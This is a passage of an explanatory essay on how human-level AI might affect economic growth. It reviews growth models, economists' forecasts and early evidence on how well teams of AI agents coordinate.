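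Cunningham adds that people have been replacing human services with machine-made ones, such as recorded music, for 200 years. Cunningham also argues that even if some people still prefer human teachers or therapists, the output of everything else can keep doubling.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because economists weight each good's growth by its share of spending. If human services took 90 percent of spending and did not grow, and everything else doubled within a year, the economy would grow by about 10 percent. The preference for human service would then limit measured growth even if nothing limited AI's own work. But Trammell forecasts that the share spent on human services will stay small, which would make the effect minor.

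### If AI can do every task

Cunningham's main reply to all these objections is that if only people can do some task, human-level AI has not arrived. This is true almost by definition if human-level AI means AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical ones. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes when machines can take over every task. The two sides disagree mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks, and Cunningham asks why economists who predict modest growth are so confident that it will take decades.

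This reply to the bottleneck argument works only under Cunningham's definition of human-level AI. Many forecasts are about an AI with the cognitive skills of a well-educated adult or a drop-in remote worker, which would leave plenty of tasks to people. Anyone who predicts that kind of AI within a few years and then uses Cunningham's definition to dismiss bottlenecks has switched definitions.

Restrepo offers a way to tell which human tasks would still matter if AI could do every task with a finite amount of computing. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when that work also expands or becomes ever more valuable. Producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order are likely examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts,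 hospitality, customer support and academic economics as examples.

In this model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. If AI produced more and more energy while people grew a fixed amount of food, food would become so valuable that using computers to grow it would be worthwhile, however much computing that took. There is no such reason to automate supplementary work, so people may keep some of it without slowing growth. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as the supply of computing. If AI also does research, output grows about a third faster than that, given the estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

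Whether the preference for human service limits growth depends on whether the work is supplementary or a bottleneck. Therapy is supplementary if people want only a few hours a week with a human therapist however rich they get, and a bottleneck if they would pay ever larger sums for it as they got richer. Restrepo thinks enough computing can make up for the absence of a human, for example through an AI therapist that is always available and does not tire. The art prints are evidence against this. When buyers want a thing because a person made it, no amount of computing will produce it, so the assumption that AI can do everything with a finite amount of computing fails.

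Other limits don't depend on what AI can do. Land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth, as Cunningham accepts, though they allow a burst of growth first. AI could find more energy and use land better, but it can't increase the supply of some kinds of land, such as seafront.

Experiments and waiting times are a different sort of limit. A 12-year-old whisky will still take 12 years to mature in an economy run by AI. This wait delays growth more than it caps it, because a distillery can fill ten thousand barrels at once. Delays add up when each step depends on the result of the last. If each new drug needs three two-year trials in a row, a million AI researchers could start trials of many drugs at the same time, but none would reach patients in less than six years.

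## What economic models and forecasters expect

To turn these arguments into a forecast, economists must estimate how much work AI will do, how cheaply, and how fast investors will build the machines it runs on. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates, published since 2023, of how much growth AI will add. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The models often use similar formulas, so much of this gap comes from their inputs.

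### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues modelled the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their model, AI does only cognitive work, in occupations that employ 62 percent of workers, such as management, sales and office jobs. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. They describe three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

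| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work actually uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving where AI is in use | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
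| Labour share (60% before AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Effect on jobs | Unemployment up 0.1 points | Cognitive employment down 4% | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

The first two labour shares come from putting the inputs into the model's equations, on the assumption that displaced workers find new jobs.

In the substantial scenario, AI raises productivity by about 3 percent. Multiplying the labour share (0.6) by the two shares of work (0.30 and 0.40) and the cost saving in logarithms (0.45) gives 0.032. Most of the other five percentage points of the GDP gain come from investment. When AI shifts tasks from people to machines, owning machines becomes more profitable, so investors add about 14 percent more of them.

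In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, while everyone else earns 34 percent more, because a bigger economy needs more of the work that AI can't do. Many displaced office workers are still looking for that work in 2030. If they could change jobs immediately, then by the model's equations, GDP would be 43 percent higher instead of 32 percent.

Even the extreme scenario falls short of full human-level AI, because AI does 30 percent of all work, which is almost half of today's cognitive work, and none of the physical work. The same equations give a rough estimate of output if AI did all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's cost saving. If everyone who lost a job found a physical or personal one, output would be about 2.4 times what it would be without AI, or 4.1 times once capital had fully caught up. Korinek and colleagues do not model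 this case. They stop at 2030, largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

### Why GATE gives faster growth

In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when 30 percent of tasks are automated, and 30 percent a year when 50 to 70 percent are automated. The elasticity of substitution explains little of the difference from the Anthropic Institute model's results, because the two values are close. It is 0.61 in GATE (a substitution parameter of −0.65) and 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute model.

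The results are also more similar than they look. In the extreme scenario, AI also does 30 percent of all work, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. The results differ more in timing, since GATE's standard settings produce 23 percent growth as early as 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely.

GATE's speed comes mainly from investment. In the model, society invests whatever amount is best for it in the long run, which for 2025 came to $25 trillion in AI, or 24 percent of world output. Actual capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI suggests that the world may be investing too little, but admits that it can't fully explain the gap. It seems at least as likely that the model leaves out something investors know about.

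The gain in output also depends on the cost of AI work. In the extreme scenario, AI does a task for 45 percent of what a person would cost, and output is 43 percent higher than without AI. If AI did the same tasks for free, output would be about 91 percent higher. Both figures again assume that workers change jobs at once. GATE is closer to the free case, because its AI workforce keeps growing as chips and software improve. It also doesn't model robots separately, so physical tasks don't have to wait for factories to build robots.

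Epoch AI tested three assumptions that slow growth in its GATE model: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, which is below the 15 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Growth becomes explosive only around full automation under these assumptions.

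Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, according to a remark that Cunningham quotes. Erdil has longer timelines than GATE and also points to uncertainty about the model itself. GATE provides better evidence that partial automation could speed up growth a lot than about when this might happen.

A model by Korinek and Suh (2024), also in Cunningham's collection, addresses full human-level AI more directly. In the model, if AI can do all work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year. Wages eventually fall by about 85 percent, because people then compete with machines that investors can keep adding.

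### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.71 percent in total over ten years.

Acemoglu's calculation starts from the estimate that AI could help with 20 percent of US work tasks. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Each automated task would save 27 percent of its labour cost, and labour is about 57 percent of total cost. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.27 and 0.57 gives 0.0071, or 0.71 percent. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53 percent because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

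Korinek and colleagues use essentially the same multiplication as Acemoglu, but the inputs of their extreme scenario give 14 percent, 20 times his result. In that scenario, AI does more than six times as much of the work and saves about twice as much on each task, or three times as much in the logarithms that the model uses. Even economists who agree on the method find it hard to choose the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reviewed the evidence for each number in Acemoglu's formula and estimated 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly as much as Acemoglu expected in a decade. Economists at the OECD used a more detailed model and estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for the United States. International Monetary Fund economists adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe and found about 1 percent over five years.

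Neither of Acemoglu's inputs describes the AI systems of 2026, because the 20 percent comes from ratings made in 2023 and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision. But actual use is still below his estimate of 4.6 percent, since Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of all work in mid-2026 at about 1.4 percent. Acemoglu's figure, which was not a forecast for human-level AI, may still turn out to be right for an economy that adopts AI slowly and only for some office tasks.

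### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked directly about much more capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it. Only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known.

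The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

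The growth they expected was far from explosive. These are the median forecasts for yearly GDP growth:

| | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

For comparison, US growth averaged about 4 percent a year between 1951 and 1973. The economists most often explained such modest forecasts by saying that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and cars did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

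Cunningham finds these answers hard to reconcile with the scenario, which describes AI in 2030 that comes close to doing everything people can do, with two more decades of progress to follow. Yet the economists expected growth in the late 2040s to be only 1.5 percentage points higher in this scenario than under slow progress. Some people told Cunningham that the forecasts were moderate because such AI could also damage the economy. Cunningham replies that the forecasters should then have given much wider ranges. The low end of the range should also have fallen, but it rose. The economists saw a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1.0 percent if progress was rapid, compared with a 10 percent chance that it would be below 0.4 percent all things considered.

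The forecasts for 2025–2029 are easy to defend because the rapid scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, so most of the growth they cover would come before AI had those abilities. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms could delay its use.

The forecast of 3.5 percent annual growth in the late 2040s is harder to defend. The economists clearly did not expect output to grow tenfold between 2030 and 2045 and then slow to that rate, although the survey left room for this by asking about only two five-year periods. They expected the median household to earn only $100,000 in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about $81,000 in 2023.

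A better defence is that AI surpasses humans at *most* tasks in this scenario, which leaves some to people. Suppose it does 80 percent of all work at no cost, and the people it replaces do nothing else. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises fivefold. Over 25 years, that adds 6.6 points a year to growth, far more than the economists expected. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, output only doubles, which adds 2.8 points. If adoption is also slow, the extra growth could come close to 1.5 points. The economists' answers therefore make sense only for someone who expects both severe bottlenecks and slow adoption.

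Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

The survey is relevant to another of Cunningham's claims, that forecasters disagree mostly about how capable AI will become and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for more than 80 percent of it, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI for 16 percent, and disagreement about how capable AI would become for only 0.3 percent.

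This is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. The economists expected growth of 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress, so even large disagreements about which was more likely could hardly change their forecasts. Two people who both imagined rapid progress may also have pictured different AI systems. Karger and colleagues accept this second problem but consider it small, because the written answers that departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, with faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The survey does show that many economists expect ordinary growth even when asked to assume rapid AI progress.

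### Forecasts from the AI industry, and a bet against them

People in the AI industry often give much higher numbers, and Moll and Imas list several. Dario Amodei has said AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

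Moll and Imas stress that their baseline of 4 to 5 percent is very uncertain and not a forecast. They suspect that AI insiders see how fast their surroundings are changing and assume that the rest of the economy will follow. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the insiders are wrong, because people who work with a new technology may also be the first to notice what it can do.

Moll's side and MacAskill's have bet on whether US output per person will grow 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The bet tests only part of this disagreement. It settles as soon as official data show such growth. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

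Moll would therefore win the bet if growth were 12 percent, even though that is far above the 4 to 5 percent baseline and well within Amodei's range. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would come very close to the bet's threshold. Its GDP growth of 15 percent would be about 14.6 percent per person if the population grew as fast as the model's labour force.

The odds are also an imperfect guide to what the two sides believe. The stakes rise with inflation but not with incomes, so MacAskill's side would collect its winnings in a world where many people had become much richer and the money mattered less. (MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.)

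### What the economic data show so far

Official figures for US growth look ordinary. GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and labour productivity by 1.9 percent. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) reports that professional forecasters' median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues still described AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted, although its use had grown rapidly.

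The AI industry's rapid growth hardly shows in these figures. Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put the US "AI economy" at about $250 billion in 2025, according to Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult*. They estimate that it grows by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for inflation and improvements in quality. But it is still less than 1 percent of US GDP, and most of its growth comes from each dollar buying far more and better AI work. Spending on AI has grown much more slowly.

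Both sides can accept all of this. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth only after long and variable delays. Cunningham's argument concerns AI that can do every human task, so ordinary growth before such AI exists does not count against it. GATE's standard path is harder to defend, because investment is far below the level it requires.

The three scenarios in the Anthropic Institute model would have been hard to tell apart from productivity figures by mid-2026. All three start from the estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work at that time. With the savings the scenarios assume, AI would have raised productivity by a total of 0.25 percent since 2024 in the modest scenario and 0.38 percent in the extreme one. Normal year-to-year variation in the economy would hide a difference that small. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so growth in 2028 and 2029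 would be the first real test of which one is closest.

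## Whether teams of AI agents can grow larger than teams of people

The models behind these forecasts count AI workers but leave out how well they work together. This matters little for many goods, since two bakeries with ten staff each bake about as much bread as one with twenty. But a large computer program or a hard mathematical proof is a single job, so a firm that wants it done sooner has to put more workers on it. People get in each other's way long before a team reaches a thousand. If AI agents did not, a firm could do things with them that it could never do by hiring people. For this question, human-level AI only has to match an average person at desk work, which is also the kind of work used in experiments on teams of agents.

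### Why each extra person adds less

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. That is 10 pairs in a team of five and 1,225 in a team of fifty. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and every pair needs a weekly half-hour meeting. The team's total time for other work peaks at 820 hours a week, when it has 40 people. That is about as much as 20 people could do if they never had to meet. In a team of 81, meetings would fill everyone's week.

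Firms avoid most of these meetings by appointing managers who pass information along, but some of it gets lost at every handoff. If a tenth of the detail is lost each time, about two-thirds is left after four handoffs. People in large firms also pursue their own aims. For example, a department head may want a bigger department whether or not the firm needs one.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Suppose five programmers have four weeks of work left, and the firm sends five more to help. If each of the original five spends two weeks teaching a newcomer, all ten then need two more weeks, and the project ends when it would have ended without the newcomers. Any time they spend dividing up the work again, or talking within the 35 new pairs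 of coworkers, makes it late. Copies of an AI agent might avoid the teaching, because a copy made in the middle of a project can start with everything the original knows about it. They would still have to divide the work and keep each other informed.

In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978), the economist Robert Lucas based a theory of firm size on the limits of managers. A manager who directs twice as many workers and machines gets less than twice the output, because one person's span of control is limited. The economy therefore has many firms, and the best managers run the largest ones. If doubling everything a manager directs raises output by 80 percent, a manager who gets 10 percent more out of the same workers and machines would run a firm nearly twice as large.

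### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to everyone in the firm, including AI workers. In their model, each worker has task skills, which they call competence, and a separate ability to work with others, which they call coordination. Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in small and large firms. Coordination determines how output changes as the firm grows. In their main example,

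output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here m is the number of workers, L is the firm's competence and c is its average coordination. The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which is 2.4 for someone working alone, 4.5 in a team of six and never more than 5.75. The third factor is the loss from workers splitting their attention among colleagues, minus what they gain by building on each other's work. If c is 0.75, it reduces output per worker by 39 percent in a team of six and by 47 percent in a team of twelve.

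The gain from dividing work levels off and the cost keeps rising, so output per worker peaks at a best size of

1.75/(1 − c) − 1

If c is 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six workers. If everyone in the firm has a c of 0.97, the best size is about 57 workers. L does not appear in this formula, so when workers get better at their tasks, the firm becomes more productive but its best size doesn't change.

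| Coordination (c) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size (c of 0.75 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 142 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 179 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 196 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 207 |

Better coordination can therefore produce enormous firms without raising output per worker much. When c rises from 0.97 to 0.999, the best size grows thirtyfold, but each worker produces only 15 percent more. The last column can't rise above 209 while c is below 1.

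Imas and colleagues apply the formula to an economy of 14 people. Six coders and six writers each score 9 at their own trade and 1 at the other, with a c of 0.75. Two coordinators score 1 at both trades but have a c of 0.97. A firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill, so it is 1.8 if the firm employs only coders and 5 if it employs equal numbers of coders and writers. A team of six coders produces 5 units per person, while a team of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 per person. A team of these people could therefore outperform an AI that is more competent than any one of them. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

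A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70 times the cost of running one AI copy. On a team with six specialists, the same person earns 2.41 times that cost, and the specialists earn 4.15 times. But adding one coordinator raises the best team size only from six to seven, because the best size depends on the team's average coordination.

### The four regimes

AI can then improve in either ability, which gives four cases. The example has two markets, a large one that can absorb any amount of output and a small one where demand runs out at 200 units.

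| Regime | Task skills of the AI | Coordination of the AI | AI-only firms | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | About average | About 0.78 | About 7 copies | All keep their jobs, at lower pay |
| Supercompetent | Better than every person at both tasks | About 0.78 | About 7 copies | Specialists serve the small market, and coordinators work with AI |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best people | Above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists keep their jobs, and some coordinators lose theirs |
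| Superintelligent | Better than every person at both tasks | Above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists work in the small market, and coordinators lose their jobs |

Minimal AGI lowers specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' pay from 2.41 to 1.30. Firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like, which increases supply and lowers the price of what people produce.

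With supercompetent AI, the order of the two wages reverses. Coordinators, whose skill was the hardest to see in a test of individual ability, earn 0.48, and specialists earn 0.39. A coder adds little to an AI that is better than anyone at coding and writing, but someone who helps seven copies work together raises the output of all seven, and each copy now produces a lot.

Both wages are far lower than before AI, but so is the price of the product. By the model's formula, a supercompetent copy makes at least 26 units, so the price falls from 0.3 to less than 0.04. A coordinator's pay then buys at least 12 units, compared with 8 before AI. A specialist's pay buys at least 10, compared with almost 14. Coordinators could therefore end up better off, at least as buyers of this product.

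If coordination rises above 1, output per copy keeps increasing however large the firm becomes. A large firm can then always undercut a small one, so in a big enough market one firm ends up with nearly all the output. Hiring people would not have this effect, because in this model human firms always reach a size beyond which growth makes them less productive.

Just above the threshold, though, the gain from size is small. If c is 1.04, a firm that grows from a thousand copies to a million produces only 32 percent more per copy. It would have to grow about 33 million-fold to double its output per copy. Crossing the threshold could therefore change which firms survive long before it had much effect on total output. Imas and colleagues add that firms would shrink again if coordination kept improving, because fewer copies could supply the whole market. They also think regulation, limited capacity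 and competition between AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

AI workers can still add a great deal below the threshold. If an AI firm works best with seven copies, the economy can run a million such firms, then two million. Total output grows with the number of firms as long as customers want the product. The limit on team size matters most for work that many separate small teams can't do.

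### What depends on the chosen numbers

Imas and colleagues prove some of these results under fairly general conditions, including that firms become tiny relative to a growing market if AI coordination is below the threshold, and that output becomes concentrated in giant firms if it is above. Other results come from numbers they picked to make the example concrete, and they call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'".

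The best firm size of six depends on setting a constant to 1.75. In another example the constant is 3, which would make the best size eleven. Wages depend on the skill scores, the size of the two markets and the price of a copy, so the model shows that coordinators can earn more than specialists beside highly competent AI, but not that they generally will. Specialists keep their jobs under superintelligence only in an example where the AI has barely crossed both thresholds. The result that competence leaves firm size unchanged follows from the assumption that competence multiplies output equally at every size.

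In another of their examples, people fare much worse. Anyone who stops working can get 1 instead of 0.25, and AI scores 4 at both tasks. When AI coordination passes about 0.85, well below the threshold of 1, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. If AI coordination is instead 0.96 and AI slowly gets better at the tasks, mixed firms replace their specialists gradually.

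No one has measured c for people either. Some companies employ more than a million people, which would require a c of 0.999998 by this formula. Real firms reach that size through layers of management, divisions and shared rules. The model does not represent these separately, so it is more useful for working out the effects of good coordination than for predicting how large an AI firm could get.

### Firms made of copies

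Imas and colleagues give several reasons why copies of one AI might coordinate better than people. The copies have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They can share their complete working notes instead of a summary, and they can pursue a common goal instead of their own careers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a whole company built this way, with AI that can do basically anything a person can.

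Patel's example is Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and has to rely on filtered reports. An AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. The copies would review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation following the same plan, and a central copy would then absorb what they had learned from customers and engineers. People can't combine their knowledge this way, since each needs years to learn what a colleague already knows.

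The firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen that successful companies rarely reproduce themselves because nobody can copy their people's habits and knowledge. An AI company could reproduce everything. Copying a whole team is more valuable than copying workers for cheap labour, because the new team would already have its division of work and its routines.

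Patel also uses the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because organizing some work internally costs less than arranging it on the market. If copies of an AI understand each other almost perfectly, internal costs fall and firms should grow. But Patel doubts that one firm would take over the economy. A company needs profits and losses to tell whether its plans are good, and a very large one could lose track of what customers want. Its human owners would also know far less than the AI that ran it. Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

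AI agents in 2026 lacked some of the abilities that Patel's company would need. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists ways agents differ from staff. Agents can retry from an earlier point or split into several versions that test different options, which no employee can do. But even agents with a memory system often start a new task without the lessons of earlier ones, so the central copy in Patel's company would have trouble absorbing the other agents' experience.

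Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, and to agree with what others tell them even when it is wrong. A thousand copies of a brilliant engineer would share that engineer's blind spots. A firm could instead copy a varied team, as Patel suggests, but it would first need AI workers different enough to form one.

### Early experiments with teams of agents

Early experiments on whether teams of agents outperform single ones gave very mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Every combination had the same tools, instructions and total compute.

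The best team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where a central agent could hand out separate parts of the job and check the results. On web research, the gain was 9.2 percent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Extra agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already got more than 45 percent of the tasks right.

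Mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a central checker. Larger teams also needed more turns to coordinate. The number of turns grew with team size to the power 1.72, so a team twice as large needed about three times as many. The number of pairs in a large team grows almost as the square of its size, so the agents had much the same coordination problem as people.

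Teams look worse in these results partly because the total compute was fixed. Four agents sharing one agent's compute can each do much less thinking, whereas a firm that adds three agents would normally pay for three more agents' worth of compute. The experiment therefore shows that splitting up a job often wastes compute, not that a bigger team produces less. The experiment's statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results, though it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87 percent of the task settings that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it.

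To study why teams of AI agents fail, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected records of more than 1,600 runs in seven systems for building such teams and found 14 kinds of failure. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), these fall into three groups: badly designed roles and instructions, agents working at cross-purposes, and poor checking of the result. Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41 to 87 percent from this work. These rates do not prove that a single agent would have done better, since the tasks may simply have been hard.

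*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models would not be enough, because capable members can still fail in a badly designed organization. Even sharing all information may only replace some problems with others. The failures Cemri and colleagues identified include agents losing the conversation history or repeating steps. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that these failures do not arise when each agent keeps private notes. But then an agent may never discover that another could have helped, or it may delegate a job and fail to use the answer.

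### What a larger swarm buys

In *Swarm Scaling* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord studied how the gains grow with the number of agents. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they worked at the same time, they could finish in about half the time.

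More generally, Ord found that running ten times as many agents helps about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This corresponds to the exponent λ in the equation for research, which accounts for duplicated work. Imas and colleagues put Ord's range for λ at 0.48 to 0.68, so doubling the number of agents helps as much as giving one agent 40 to 60 percent more tokens. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have made runaway AI research less likely.

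Imas and colleagues interpret this exponent as a measure of the AI's coordination. Under that interpretation, their formula gives a best team size of two to five agents, smaller than the human team of six, but the formula was not fitted to AI teams. Imas and colleagues also point out that Ord's measure leaves out the value of finishing sooner. A company racing a competitor may be willing to pay for twice as many tokens to finish in half the time.

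Imas and colleagues report that startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than other startups of the same age, which fits coordination below 1. But this headcount leaves out AI agents. A startup with 15 people and 100 agents is a larger organization than one with 20 people and no agents. Researchers would have to count both people and agents to find out whether firms are growing or shrinking, so Imas and colleagues want data on the compute that firms rent as well as on their staff.

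Adding agents brings diminishing returns partly because some steps have to wait for others. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates agents on tasks in which each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a project has 100 one-hour steps, and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order has 20. Five agents might finish in 20 hours if the other steps fit around that chain. A thousand agents could not finish sooner, even if they coordinated perfectly.

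Agents may also repeat each other's ideas. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds diminishing returns from adding agents to teams that vote or debate, even when the agents differ. Variety helped reliably only when the agents found different correct ways to reason about the problem, not when they disagreed but were all wrong. It is uncertain how far this applies to larger models or to long projects with tools.

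### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours. The agents used around 130 billion tokens, according to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, 许's Chinese news summary of an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

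That is 13 million tokens per agent, so a single agent at the same speed would have needed about a century to use as many as the whole swarm did. One agent might not have needed them all, because a swarm duplicates work. This swarm is far larger than anything in the evidence Clark describes, but if Ord's range held at this size, the four-day run did work that would have taken one agent between ten months and five years.

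In an interview shortly after the result, published as *Noam Brown* (Patel 2026), Brown nevertheless gave the use of many agents at most 10 percent of the credit. Brown thought the success came mainly from a very strong general model, and that swarms get too much attention because they are spectacular. Agents spend effort on duplicated work and communication, though Brown also said they can divide up tasks and check each other without people telling them how. Imas and colleagues add that OpenAI's researchers find it hard to train agents to cooperate, because agents easily settle into working separately.

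Using many copies can deserve a small share of the credit and still speed up the work a lot. Ten thousand copies of a weak model would probably never have solved the problem, so the strong model deserves most of the credit. But one copy of it might have taken years to find the solution. Brown's figure is also an informed guess, not a measurement, and credit is hard to divide when the result depended on both the model and the number of copies.

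More generally, Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents can solve many problems faster, but that the extra ability to solve harder problems fades very quickly and may stop growing altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of current models would repeatedly make breakthroughs on the hardest problems. This is a serious objection to treating a million AI researchers as a million times as productive as one. The objection is weaker if the models keep improving, as they did before the Navier–Stokes result, and Naam accepts that new evidence could change the conclusion.

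### Better organization of the same agents

A swarm that wastes most of its effort also leaves a lot of room for better organization. Lattimer and colleagues tested this in December 2026 by borrowing ideas from research on human management. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems in a collection of research mathematics and organized the agents in three ways:

| Organization | Problems solved, out of 23 | Solve rate |
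|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 8 | 35% |
| A team of four | 13 | 57% |
| A phased organization | 18 | 78% |

Agents often settle on one line of reasoning too early, as committees can. In the phased organization, agents must first explore alternatives, and then a team checks each promising answer. Agents organized this way solved more than twice as many problems as the independent agents, using the same underlying model.

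A difference of ten problems out of 23 is unlikely to be luck, but the five-problem difference between the team of four and the phased organization could easily be. If the phased organization also used more compute, some of its gain came from the extra compute. Mathematics is also a favourable field, because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. In a separate test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as several teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

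These gains might disappear if agents learn to organize themselves. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, had expected that people would need to design teams of agents carefully, as they would build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong, at least about the newest systems, and concludes that organizing work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do". Similarly, careful instructions for single models became much less useful once the models could plan their own steps.

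Mollick's change of mind and the mathematics result are more compatible than they first appear, because agents may be able to divide up work by themselves and still do it worse than they could. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, in which a swarm of agents built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

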